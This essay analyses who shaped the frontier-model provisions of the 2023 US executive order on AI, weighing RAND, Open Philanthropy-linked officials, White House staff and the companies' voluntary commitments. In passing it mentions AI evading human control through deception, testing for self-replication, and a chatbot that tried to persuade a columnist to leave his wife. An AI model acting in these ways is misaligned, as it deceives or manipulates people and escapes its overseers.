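# How far AI safety advocates shaped the frontier-model rules in the 2023 US executive order on AI

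## The order, its frontier-model provisions and the question of influence

Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was the Biden administration's broadest statement of AI policy. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president, and a successor can revoke it unilaterally.

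A few pages of the order dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that advises the US government, helped the White House with those pages. Some government officials had earlier worked at institutions that depended on Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. The extent of these people's influence is disputed. Senator Ted Cruz, in a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role". RAND told Fox News that its researchers gave expertise at policymakers' request, and that its president, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order.

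### A small part of a long document

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has thirteen sections and is 39 pages long. After a statement of purpose, eight principles and a long list of definitions, Sections 4 to 11 cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. The frontier-model provisions are one definition, 3(k), and three of the eight subsections of Section 4 (4.1, 4.2 and 4.6). They take up about four and a half pages.

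Counting requirements gives a similar picture. In *By the Numbers* (2023), Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 150 requirements that the order placed on federal bodies. The largest group, 21 of them, concerned hiring and keeping AI specialists in government. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more strictly in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report, and found a little over 100 actions. They list 27 requirements in Section 4, seven of which belong to the frontier-model provisions.

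These counts understate the provisions' importance. Most of the order directed agencies to write guidance, run studies or change their own practices, but Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require private companies to hand over information about products they had not yet built, which is why so much of the argument has been about a few pages.

The revocation is poor evidence of what the next administration thought of the frontier-model provisions. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda in a single list, with the AI order at item (ggg). The 2025 order's statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI.

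### Foundation models, weights, compute and red-teaming

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very large and varied body of data and can be used for many tasks. One example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training relies mostly on self-supervision, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text and a program compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts the model slightly. The program repeats this many times, using the text itself as the answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

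The numbers that the program adjusts are called model weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run or alter it. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a set of notes on the order by staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre put the cost of training a foundation model in the tens of millions of dollars and the cost of modifying one at a few hundred dollars. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can remove the refusals. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them from a developer's website, therefore gets the model without any dependable safeguards.

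Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the computers' maximum speed, multiplied by the share of that speed they achieve in practice and by the length of the training run. For the largest models, the number is so big that people write it as a power of ten. Training compute appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. However, it measures what goes into a model, so it is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

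Red-teaming, a term from military and security practice, means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. Testers might try to get a model to give instructions for making a pathogen, or see whether it can find and exploit software flaws. The order's definition covers discriminatory outputs as well as these national security dangers.

### The provisions

Section 3(k) defined the "dual-use foundation model", the legal category on which the other frontier-model provisions depend. It covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. They must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control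 through deception. A model stays in the category even if its developer has added safeguards.

Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, especially of dual-use foundation models. It also directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats.

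Under Sections 4.2(a) and (b), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Commerce was to set the technical thresholds. Until it did, default figures in the order applied, the best known of which was 10^26 operations of training compute. Scharre noted for CNAS that companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and that the order left open what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

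Sections 4.2(c) and (d) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity, and their foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities. Biden told Congress in the White House's *House Document 118-75* that these duties addressed an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. When Trump reported the order's revocation to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed that the emergency remained in effect.

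Section 4.6 covered models whose weights anyone can download, but did not regulate them. It required Commerce to consult the public on their risks and benefits and send the president a report with recommendations within 270 days. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarizes the tension behind the section: open distribution lets outside developers study a model and build on it, but also lets them remove its safeguards.

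### Who belongs to the AI safety community

The AI safety community is an informal group of researchers, funders and policy staff whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it to make weapons or because humans lose control of the systems. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. One funder in the community, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

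Funding is the easiest tie to trace, but the people it supports share the concern about AI to very different degrees. Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Lazzaro (2023) relayed a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. People may take these fellowships because they are alarmed about AI or because they want a Washington career.

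Matheny is near the center of the community by most measures. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and now runs RAND, both of which Open Philanthropy has funded. Cruz added in the Senate Commerce Committee letter that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and on the five-member trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. But the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) in the congressional record also describes a career in national security. He directed IARPA, which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, and later led White House policy on technology and national security. Someone with that background could want the government to know about frontier models for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

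Policy positions do not reliably identify members of the community either. Security hawks and effective altruists have both backed limits on exports of advanced chips to China, as the Washington Examiner observed. Estimates of the community's influence depend on who counts as a member. If that includes everyone who was ever paid by an Open Philanthropy grantee, the community was present in much of the government's AI work. Counting only people motivated mainly by catastrophic risk would require outsiders to guess at motives.

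### Three counterfactuals

Saying that the AI safety community influenced the order involves comparing what happened with what might have happened instead. People debating this publicly shift between three such comparisons.

The narrowest counterfactual removes only RAND's help and leaves the White House of 2023 as it was. Officials still want to finish an order that autumn. They might turn to NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, the AI companies or another think tank and end up with much the same text, or some technical passages might be vaguer. RAND's defense that it was answering requests is relevant here, because a request suggests that officials already wanted to do something in the area, though they may not have known what to write.

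A wider comparison is with a White House staffed by different people from 2021 onward. Matheny held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, at a time when the center got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy ($97 million between 2019 and 2021). Without Matheny and Buchanan, other people would have decided which problems deserved attention and whom to call for advice, but replacements from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies might have held similar views. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". That responds to a charge of divided loyalty, but it does not show whether a different adviser would have given different advice.

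The widest comparison is with a world in which the safety community did no research or advocacy. That world would not have CSET, at least in the form it took, or the fellowships, or much of the writing on how to regulate frontier models. The industry might look different too. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate committee in July 2023 that AI could greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two or three years. Specialists in biodefense and cybersecurity had their own reasons to worry about AI, and might have reached similar proposals later or in another form. The community could have mattered most under this comparison, which is also the hardest to test because so much else changes.

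RAND and the wider AI safety community may have influenced the order to different degrees. If safety researchers thought of an idea in 2020 and every competent adviser in Washington would have suggested it by 2023, RAND's help changed nothing, though the community as a whole may have changed a great deal. If a RAND analyst picked a figure that nobody else would have picked, RAND mattered, but possibly only to a detail. Cruz doesn't make these distinctions in the Senate Commerce Committee letter. He goes from RAND's drafts to Open Philanthropy's grants to Horizon's fellows as though each supported the same charge.

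### What each kind of evidence can show

Cruz relied most on matching text. He wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the signing. Such a match can show that two documents are related, but not, by itself, which one influenced the other. The direction is uncertain here because a witness whose colleagues are helping with a draft may well recommend what the draft already contains. Both texts may also draw on a third. The leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would red-team their models, so a shared call for red-teaming is weaker evidence of influence than a shared number or unusual wording would be.

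It is easier to rule out influence from timing than to prove it, since a proposal that appeared after the drafting finished cannot have shaped the draft. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND in October 2023, the month of the order. Matheny could spend the money as he chose, and he put it into a training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China and a research fund. The gift followed another in April and may well reflect a close relationship, but the gift and its timing are weak evidence that anyone paid for a particular clause.

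The facts about RAND's access are disputed. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter's account of Politico's reporting, RAND personnel gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4, but a RAND spokesperson described initial recommendations for some provisions. In either version, RAND had an opportunity to influence the order, and drafting text is a stronger opportunity than a meeting or a memo. However, White House lawyers and agency staff rewrite what outsiders send them, so finding out how much of RAND's wording survived would require comparing its drafts with the signed text.

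The case that outsiders were necessary is weaker if agencies were already doing something or a president had already ordered it. How much weaker depends on the date. The rules for foreign cloud customers followed an order of 19 January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term, which, as Harris and Jaikaran note, had proposed identity checks by cloud providers. Because that order came before any Biden appointment, it counts against the importance of his officials as well as of RAND. A precedent from early 2022 would count only against RAND's importance, because Matheny was then in the White House and could have contributed to it. Precedents also rarely match the later rules exactly. For example, checking a customer's identity is an older idea than reporting what AI model the customer is training.

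The White House refused or weakened some of the advocates' requests. These cases show that access had limits and that officials used their own judgment about advice, but they don't show that the accepted advice was unnecessary. A refusal can also have a cause unrelated to persuasion, since the president may have lacked the legal power to grant the request without Congress, or the advocates may have asked for more than they expected to get.

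## What the administration had already done on AI before the order

Whether the White House needed outside help with the frontier-model provisions depends partly on how much its own officials had already done. Before 2023, they worked on AI in two largely separate groups. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, dealt with software that treats people unfairly when they seek jobs, loans or medical care. A handful of national security staff dealt with China and the chips used to train large models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI became a concern for the whole White House, and the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, took over the strategy.

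### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, after a year of listening sessions, panel discussions and written comments from the public. Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who led the work at OSTP, reported to Reed. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed from the week Biden signed the order, the 73-page blueprint took months to get through the White House's approval process.

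The Blueprint has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have a say in how others use their data. They should know when an automated system is involved in a decision and how it reached its result. Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out and deal with a human instead.

The definitions in the White House's *Blueprint* cover any software or process that uses computation to make decisions or help people make them, whether or not it involves AI. The principles apply if the system could meaningfully affect someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services such as healthcare. They therefore apply to a simple formula that decides who gets unemployment benefits, but much less clearly to a powerful model that is still in training and hasn't been used for any decision. The definition also excludes "passive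 computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, so the *Blueprint* is an unlikely source for the order's rules on computing clusters and cloud companies.

Of the Blueprint's principles, the first is closest to the frontier-model provisions. The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, which sets out that principle in detail, says developers should test a system extensively before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and may need to test it again for each new setting. They should compare its performance with that of whatever it would replace, including human workers, and look for risks from deliberate misuse as well as from error. If the results are bad enough, they should be prepared to withhold or withdraw the system.

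Alongside this testing, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights calls for independent evaluation. Researchers, journalists, auditors and inspectors general should have access to the system and samples of its data, and the developer should not be able to cut them off without a good reason. The Blueprint also says developers should report regularly in plain language on the training data, the test results for different demographic groups and their efforts to reduce harm, and should make these reports public whenever possible. This is more openness than the order required, since under the order companies sent their red-team results to the government.

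The Blueprint's examples show that OSTP had in mind systems that do their jobs badly. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction model that performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms. Cameras in a company's delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. A hospital can discover this kind of failure by comparing predictions with patient outcomes. The weapons risks in the order come instead from a model doing something well. The Blueprint also covers misuse, such as stalkers using tracking devices and people making fake nude images of others, but these are harms to individuals. Its principles, definitions and chapter on safe systems never mention training compute, model weights or weapons that could cause mass casualties.

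ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), a white paper from a nonprofit that brings together government and industry technologists, treats the order's testing regime as an extension of the Blueprint's recommendations. That is fair for testing before release. However, the white paper also credits the Blueprint with anticipating the harms the order addresses, including the synthesis of new biological or chemical compounds, and the Blueprint's safety chapter contains no such example.

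The disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About This Document* states that the Blueprint is non-binding and is not US government policy, and that its principles do not limit lawful national security or intelligence work. According to The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence Bill of Rights*, officials presented it as a call to action and attached no enforcement measures. Nelson told reporters that it aimed to put equity and civil rights at the center of how Americans make and use technology.

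### The Risk Management Framework and the equity order

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, describing it as voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organization governs risk by deciding who is responsible for it, maps it by working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong, measures it by testing, and manages it by acting on the results. Congress had instructed NIST to write the framework, and NIST developed it through workshops and public comment, so a White House with different staff would probably have had a similar framework to use.

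Section 4.1 of the order built directly on the framework by directing NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI, which creates text, images and other content. RAND's influence isn't needed to explain why a White House would ask NIST to extend a guide it had published nine months earlier. Section 4.1 also directed NIST to start work on measuring dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The framework, a general method for managing risk, gave NIST much less to build on for that work.

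The White House's *Executive Order 14091* (2023), which Biden signed on 16 February, dealt mainly with racial equity across the federal government and followed an order on the same subject from his first day in office. A White House fact sheet says agencies' civil rights offices were to focus on emerging threats, including algorithmic discrimination. *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, says agencies also had to design, acquire and use AI in ways that advance equity. Unlike the Blueprint's principles, these were instructions from the president, but they applied only to federal agencies. Neither the equity order nor NIST's framework imposed obligations on companies training frontier models.

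### Computing power and the chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the same month as the Blueprint, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models and of the technology for making those chips. Ben Buchanan worked on the policy at the National Security Council and later became the White House special adviser on AI. He has described the policy's origins in two interviews, one at a public event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcribed in *International AI Policy*, 2024), and one on the ChinaTalk podcast in late 2025, after he left government (*Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*).

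Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws of AI. According to these laws, as developers increase the training compute, the data and the number of parameters together, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. A company can therefore train a few small, cheap models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text. The laws imply that whoever has the most computing power has a large advantage, although they can't be used to predict which practical abilities the larger model will have.

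Buchanan found the strongest technical evidence for the importance of computing power in a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May of that year and suggested that large investments in compute would produce better models. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policymakers should worry less about data and more about computing power. When he joined the White House in 2021, he was part of a small group who shared this conviction, including Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins.

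The group needed more than a year to turn this into policy. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them while most of the government was preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Other agencies also had to agree, because the controls would cut American chip companies off from a very large market. Buchanan recalled that someone in a meeting addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but that they were dealing with practice. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible in a few technologies, including computing, and the controls came out the next month.

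The government gave military reasons for the controls, such as China's use of American chips in developing nuclear weapons, and did not cite frontier models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the policy made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). At the CSIS event, his interviewer, Gregory Allen, observed that the legal justification for a rule need not include every reason for it, and asked whether officials in 2022 were already thinking about large general-purpose models. Buchanan wouldn't speak for his colleagues, but said he had long been sure those models were important for national security.

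Buchanan was recalling a policy he took part in and is proud of, after events had made it look farsighted. His *Foreign Affairs* article supports him on the main point, though, because he wrote it before he had a government job. By late 2022 senior officials had accepted that computing power mattered enough to justify a major intervention, and the Commerce Department had written technical limits for chips. Buchanan now thinks some of those limits used the wrong measure, which the department corrected in 2023. Officials with that experience did not need to be persuaded in 2023 that compute was worth monitoring.

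The export controls stopped Chinese buyers from getting hardware, whereas Section 4.2 of the order required American companies to explain what they were doing with theirs. An official could support the controls on grounds of military competition and see no reason for the reporting requirement. Still, the controls weaken the claim that RAND introduced the White House to the idea of regulating AI through compute in 2023, though Buchanan traces his own view of compute partly to research by the future founders of Anthropic.

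### ChatGPT and the May 2023 meeting

ChatGPT made AI a political subject. In early 2023 a *New York Times* columnist described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to persuade him to leave his wife, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the column reached people with no technical background. Buchanan's group had been trying to get the government to act on AI when few people were paying attention, and now colleagues across the White House wanted to act too.

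Reed was one of them. According to the profile, Reed, a longtime Democratic policy adviser, had concluded that Washington failed to control social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. That spring he met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Reed had helped set up in 2018. They warned him that AI tools would soon find holes in computer code and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed worried most that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. He said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do."

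He went on to chair meetings on AI in the Roosevelt Room, scheduled for three times a week. Sullivan and the heads of the National Economic Council and OSTP were among the regular participants. Security officials worried about Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that a patchwork of national rules would stifle American companies. At a cabinet meeting that summer, someone asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it couldn't. Biden also asked his cabinet to study how to classify the power of new AI models, among other questions. This suggests that officials were looking for a line between frontier models and the rest, but it doesn't show where they would have drawn it on their own.

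In May 2023 the White House invited the chief executives of four leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the profile, officials told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might accept.

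The administration mentioned in its July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it was already developing an executive order. It had therefore decided to issue one at least three months before the signing, and two months before the Senate testimony by RAND's Jeff Alstott that Cruz compared with the final text. Reed's history with social media companies is enough to explain that decision, but it explains the provisions about model weights and weapons much less well.

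### The voluntary commitments

The White House announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the first seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

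The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The table compares them with the frontier-model provisions that followed.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Nearest frontier-model provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Internal and outside testing for all major public releases, covering weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Testing guidelines (4.1) and reports of results (4.2) |
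| 2. Sharing information | A forum where companies develop safety standards and exchange warnings about dangerous abilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | Partly the NIST guidelines (4.1) |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Access only for staff who need it, secure storage and a program to detect insider threats | Reports on who holds the weights and how companies protect them (4.2) |
| 4. Finding flaws after release | Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report problems | None |
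| 5. Marking AI content | Watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images | None, although Section 2(a) includes labeling as a goal |
| 6. Public reporting | Reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | Reports to the government (4.2) |
| 7. Research on social harms | Work on bias, discrimination and privacy | None |
| 8. Beneficial uses | Systems to help with problems such as climate change and cancer | None |

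The first and third commitments are much closer to the order than anything in the Blueprint. Companies promised to test whether a model could make it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and protect them as well as their most valuable trade secrets. So three months before the signing, the main companies had agreed with the White House that it was reasonable to expect them to test for weapons risks and secure their weights.

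The commitments contain much less about the mechanisms that the order later used. Where they refer to particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then available, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as the benchmarks. They do not specify how to measure overall power, and they do not mention training compute. The companies did not promise to tell the government before they trained a model. Under the sixth commitment, they would publish safety evaluations when they released a model, as long as publishing was responsible, but they had considerable choice over what to include.

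Critics called the commitments toothless. According to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), some of the commitments involved outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. Officials answered that these were the commitments they could get in a month. They also presented them as temporary. The White House document calls them "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same ground. The administration had announced mandatory rules on testing and weights as the next stage, regardless of what RAND advised that year.

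The commitments are not evidence of what would have happened without the AI safety community. Amodei was one of the four executives at the May meeting, and his company and OpenAI both employed people who had worried about catastrophic risks for years. Ordinary concerns about terrorism or hacking make it especially hard to explain the promise to test whether models could copy themselves. That promise reflects a fear that people could lose control of an AI system, which appears in neither the Blueprint's safety chapter nor Buchanan's account of the chip controls. Safety researchers inside the companies may therefore deserve some of the credit for red-teaming and the security of weights.

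### One policy or several

At the CSIS event on 9 December 2024, Allen told Buchanan that an earlier panelist thought the Blueprint and the order seemed to come from one administration, and the national security memorandum on AI, which Biden had issued that October, from another. Buchanan disagreed. He considered the documents consistent and said that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people." He said the order made much of the Blueprint's vision more concrete, within a narrower scope.

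The claim about authorship holds mainly for the most senior officials. Reed guided the Blueprint and led the creation of the order. But Buchanan himself credited Nelson and her OSTP team with the Blueprint, and he named a different group when describing the chip controls. His claim of consistency is easier to accept but shows less, because two documents can be consistent simply by dealing with different problems.

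The order's text gives some support to the view that the Blueprint's influence lay outside safety policy. Section 2 lists the order's eight principles. The principle on equity and civil rights, 2(d), promises to build on the Blueprint, NIST's framework and Executive Order 14091. The principle on safety and security, 2(a), names the dangers of AI in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but cites none of those three documents. Section 2(a) would have been the natural place to mention the Blueprint if the drafters had thought of it as the foundation for their safety policy.

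That evidence is limited, because the drafters also cited NIST's framework only under equity in those principles and then relied on it in Section 4.1. Where they cited a document is therefore a poor guide to how they used it. Section 2(a) also calls for testing before use and monitoring afterward, much as the Blueprint does. The idea that developers should check their systems before releasing them may well have reached the order through OSTP, NIST or the companies' promises in July, but it was too common by then to trace to any one source.

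The panelist's grouping fits most of the order, which Buchanan described as dealing with healthcare, hiring and housing and with "some national security, but not a ton". It fits the frontier-model provisions poorly, because they are closer to the memorandum the order commissioned on using large general-purpose models for national security. The order combined the administration's two approaches to AI, and its frontier-model provisions came largely from the national security side and from the July commitments. But neither the chip controls nor the commitments required an American company to tell the government before training a model, however large.

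## Who drafted the order: White House officials, RAND staff and advisers with Open Philanthropy ties

Bruce Reed led work on the order at the White House, where Ben Buchanan was the special adviser on AI, and RAND staff sent written material. Buchanan had come from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on emerging technology. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether the money changed the order's text or whether the White House would have consulted the same experts regardless of who had funded their earlier work.

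### Bruce Reed and the chief of staff's office

Reed made his career in domestic policy. He was President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and later Vice President Biden's chief of staff, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. From 2015 to 2020 he worked with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, and the group hired him again after the Biden administration to run its AI program. It credits him with leading the government-wide effort that produced the voluntary commitments and the order. An employer has reason to praise a new hire, but nobody seems to dispute that Reed led this work.

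His contacts from those years also reached the president. Tristan Harris, who had met Reed that spring, was among the experts Biden met in San Francisco on 20 June 2023, as Harris recounted in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, was there too, according to Fortune (2023). Biden spoke that day of making sure AI systems "are safe before they are released". Reed's known ties were to people who had fought social media companies over privacy and children, rather than to effective altruism, and his worry about scammers fits that background.

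Reed's boss, Jeff Zients, had become chief of staff in February 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming a political subject. Diamond reported for CNN that June, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that Zients's office was steering the policy and that a senior official called him an "accelerator". In early April an aide had demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office by asking it to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. Zients, Reed and Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, attended the meeting, which also covered AI's effects on cybersecurity and jobs.

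A White House (2023) readout lists ten senior officials at the May meeting with the heads of four AI companies. The officials included the vice president, the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the White House counsel. Apart from Prabhakar, an engineer, they were mostly lawyers, economists and political advisers. They could decide that the government should act on powerful models, but they would need someone else to tell them how to define such a model.

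By June, officials had decided to use executive orders and told Diamond they were preparing some for the summer, along with an inventory of existing regulations that might apply to AI and the gaps between them. They wouldn't describe the orders, so it isn't clear whether they already planned to require reporting by frontier developers. The decision to act came at least four months before the signing, a month earlier than the July announcement of the voluntary commitments would suggest. When those commitments came out, Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the White House wanted to pull "every lever of the federal government" and would also need legislation.

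Barack Obama also contributed to the order. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said he had helped draft the policy, but the details suggest his role was closer to advising. TheBlaze, relaying a report by NBC News, wrote that Biden and Obama spoke by phone in June, and that Biden then asked Obama to consult his team. Obama stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and gave them his views on the order. "Helped draft" may therefore mean anything from writing clauses to talking with the officials in charge, and the same uncertainty affects the reports about RAND.

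On Thursday 26 October, Biden reviewed the order with his aides in the Oval Office, in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70, according to Fortune (2023). His cabinet and his science advisory council had each discussed AI at two meetings in the preceding months. Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog. The length of the Oval Office meeting suggests that Biden did more than sign what his staff gave him, although he is unlikely to have chosen a figure for training compute himself.

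### Ben Buchanan

Buchanan was on leave from Georgetown University, where he was a professor and directed CSET's CyberAI project. He became special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast that interviewed him a year later. He told ChinaTalk that in one of his later White House jobs he worked with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy side, where he had more control. He said Sullivan, Reed and ultimately Biden gave him and his colleagues "top cover at every turn". So one of the people who had argued for the chip controls was also the White House's chief specialist on the order during the last months of drafting.

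On Washington AI Network, Buchanan said the order would make companies show the government that they were doing the tests they had promised in July. He called one other official, Elizabeth Kelly, "a key partner in the executive order". She later led the US AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department that studies how to test AI systems. She gets much less attention than Jason Matheny in the argument over who wrote the order, although by Buchanan's account she was one of the people most closely involved in the order.

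In March 2025 Buchanan told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that "we were building a foundation for something that was coming", though it would arrive only after the administration had left office, according to *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, which reproduces part of the interview. This is good evidence that at least one drafter had in mind AI systems far beyond those of 2023. The AI safety community shares that expectation, but so did the heads of the leading AI companies, whom the White House was meeting regularly. Buchanan also cited national security and economic strength as the next administration's reasons for acting, the same grounds on which he had justified the chip controls.

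He told ChinaTalk that the government's ability to understand new technology was "nascent" when he arrived and improved over four years. Agencies probably hired more than a thousand people to work on AI in 2023 and 2024. The count was still in the hundreds by June 2024, so most of them presumably arrived after Biden signed the order.

When asked what moves technology policy, Buchanan stressed the value of technical knowledge, whether it comes from someone in government or at a think tank, though he acknowledged that money and corporate lobbying also matter. His answer suggests how RAND could have been influential without pressuring anyone. A small staff with a deadline will often keep a competent outside draft because they lack the knowledge and time to rewrite it.

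### Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott

Matheny had no White House job at any point during the drafting of the order. He left his White House posts, at the National Security Council and OSTP, in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed and most of a year before Reed's meetings on AI. He became president of RAND the next month. *Jason Matheny* (2023), his official RAND biography, lists a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health.

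He could still have affected the order through the people he had hired and worked with. Buchanan recalled on ChinaTalk that Matheny, looking at what the group had found in chips, asked whether they could do the same "for 10 other things". Someone whose job is to keep the country ahead in technology would naturally ask this, and the group later took similar action on equipment for biology.

Critics prefer to quote a speech that Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025) has the fullest extracts. Matheny told the audience that his time at IARPA, the intelligence research agency, had convinced him there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists to pick. He said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, as could contractors and think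 tank experts outside government. In the article, an unnamed former Defense Department official said Matheny had then deliberately placed people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants a wide range of views in policymaking and encourages talented young people to enter public service.

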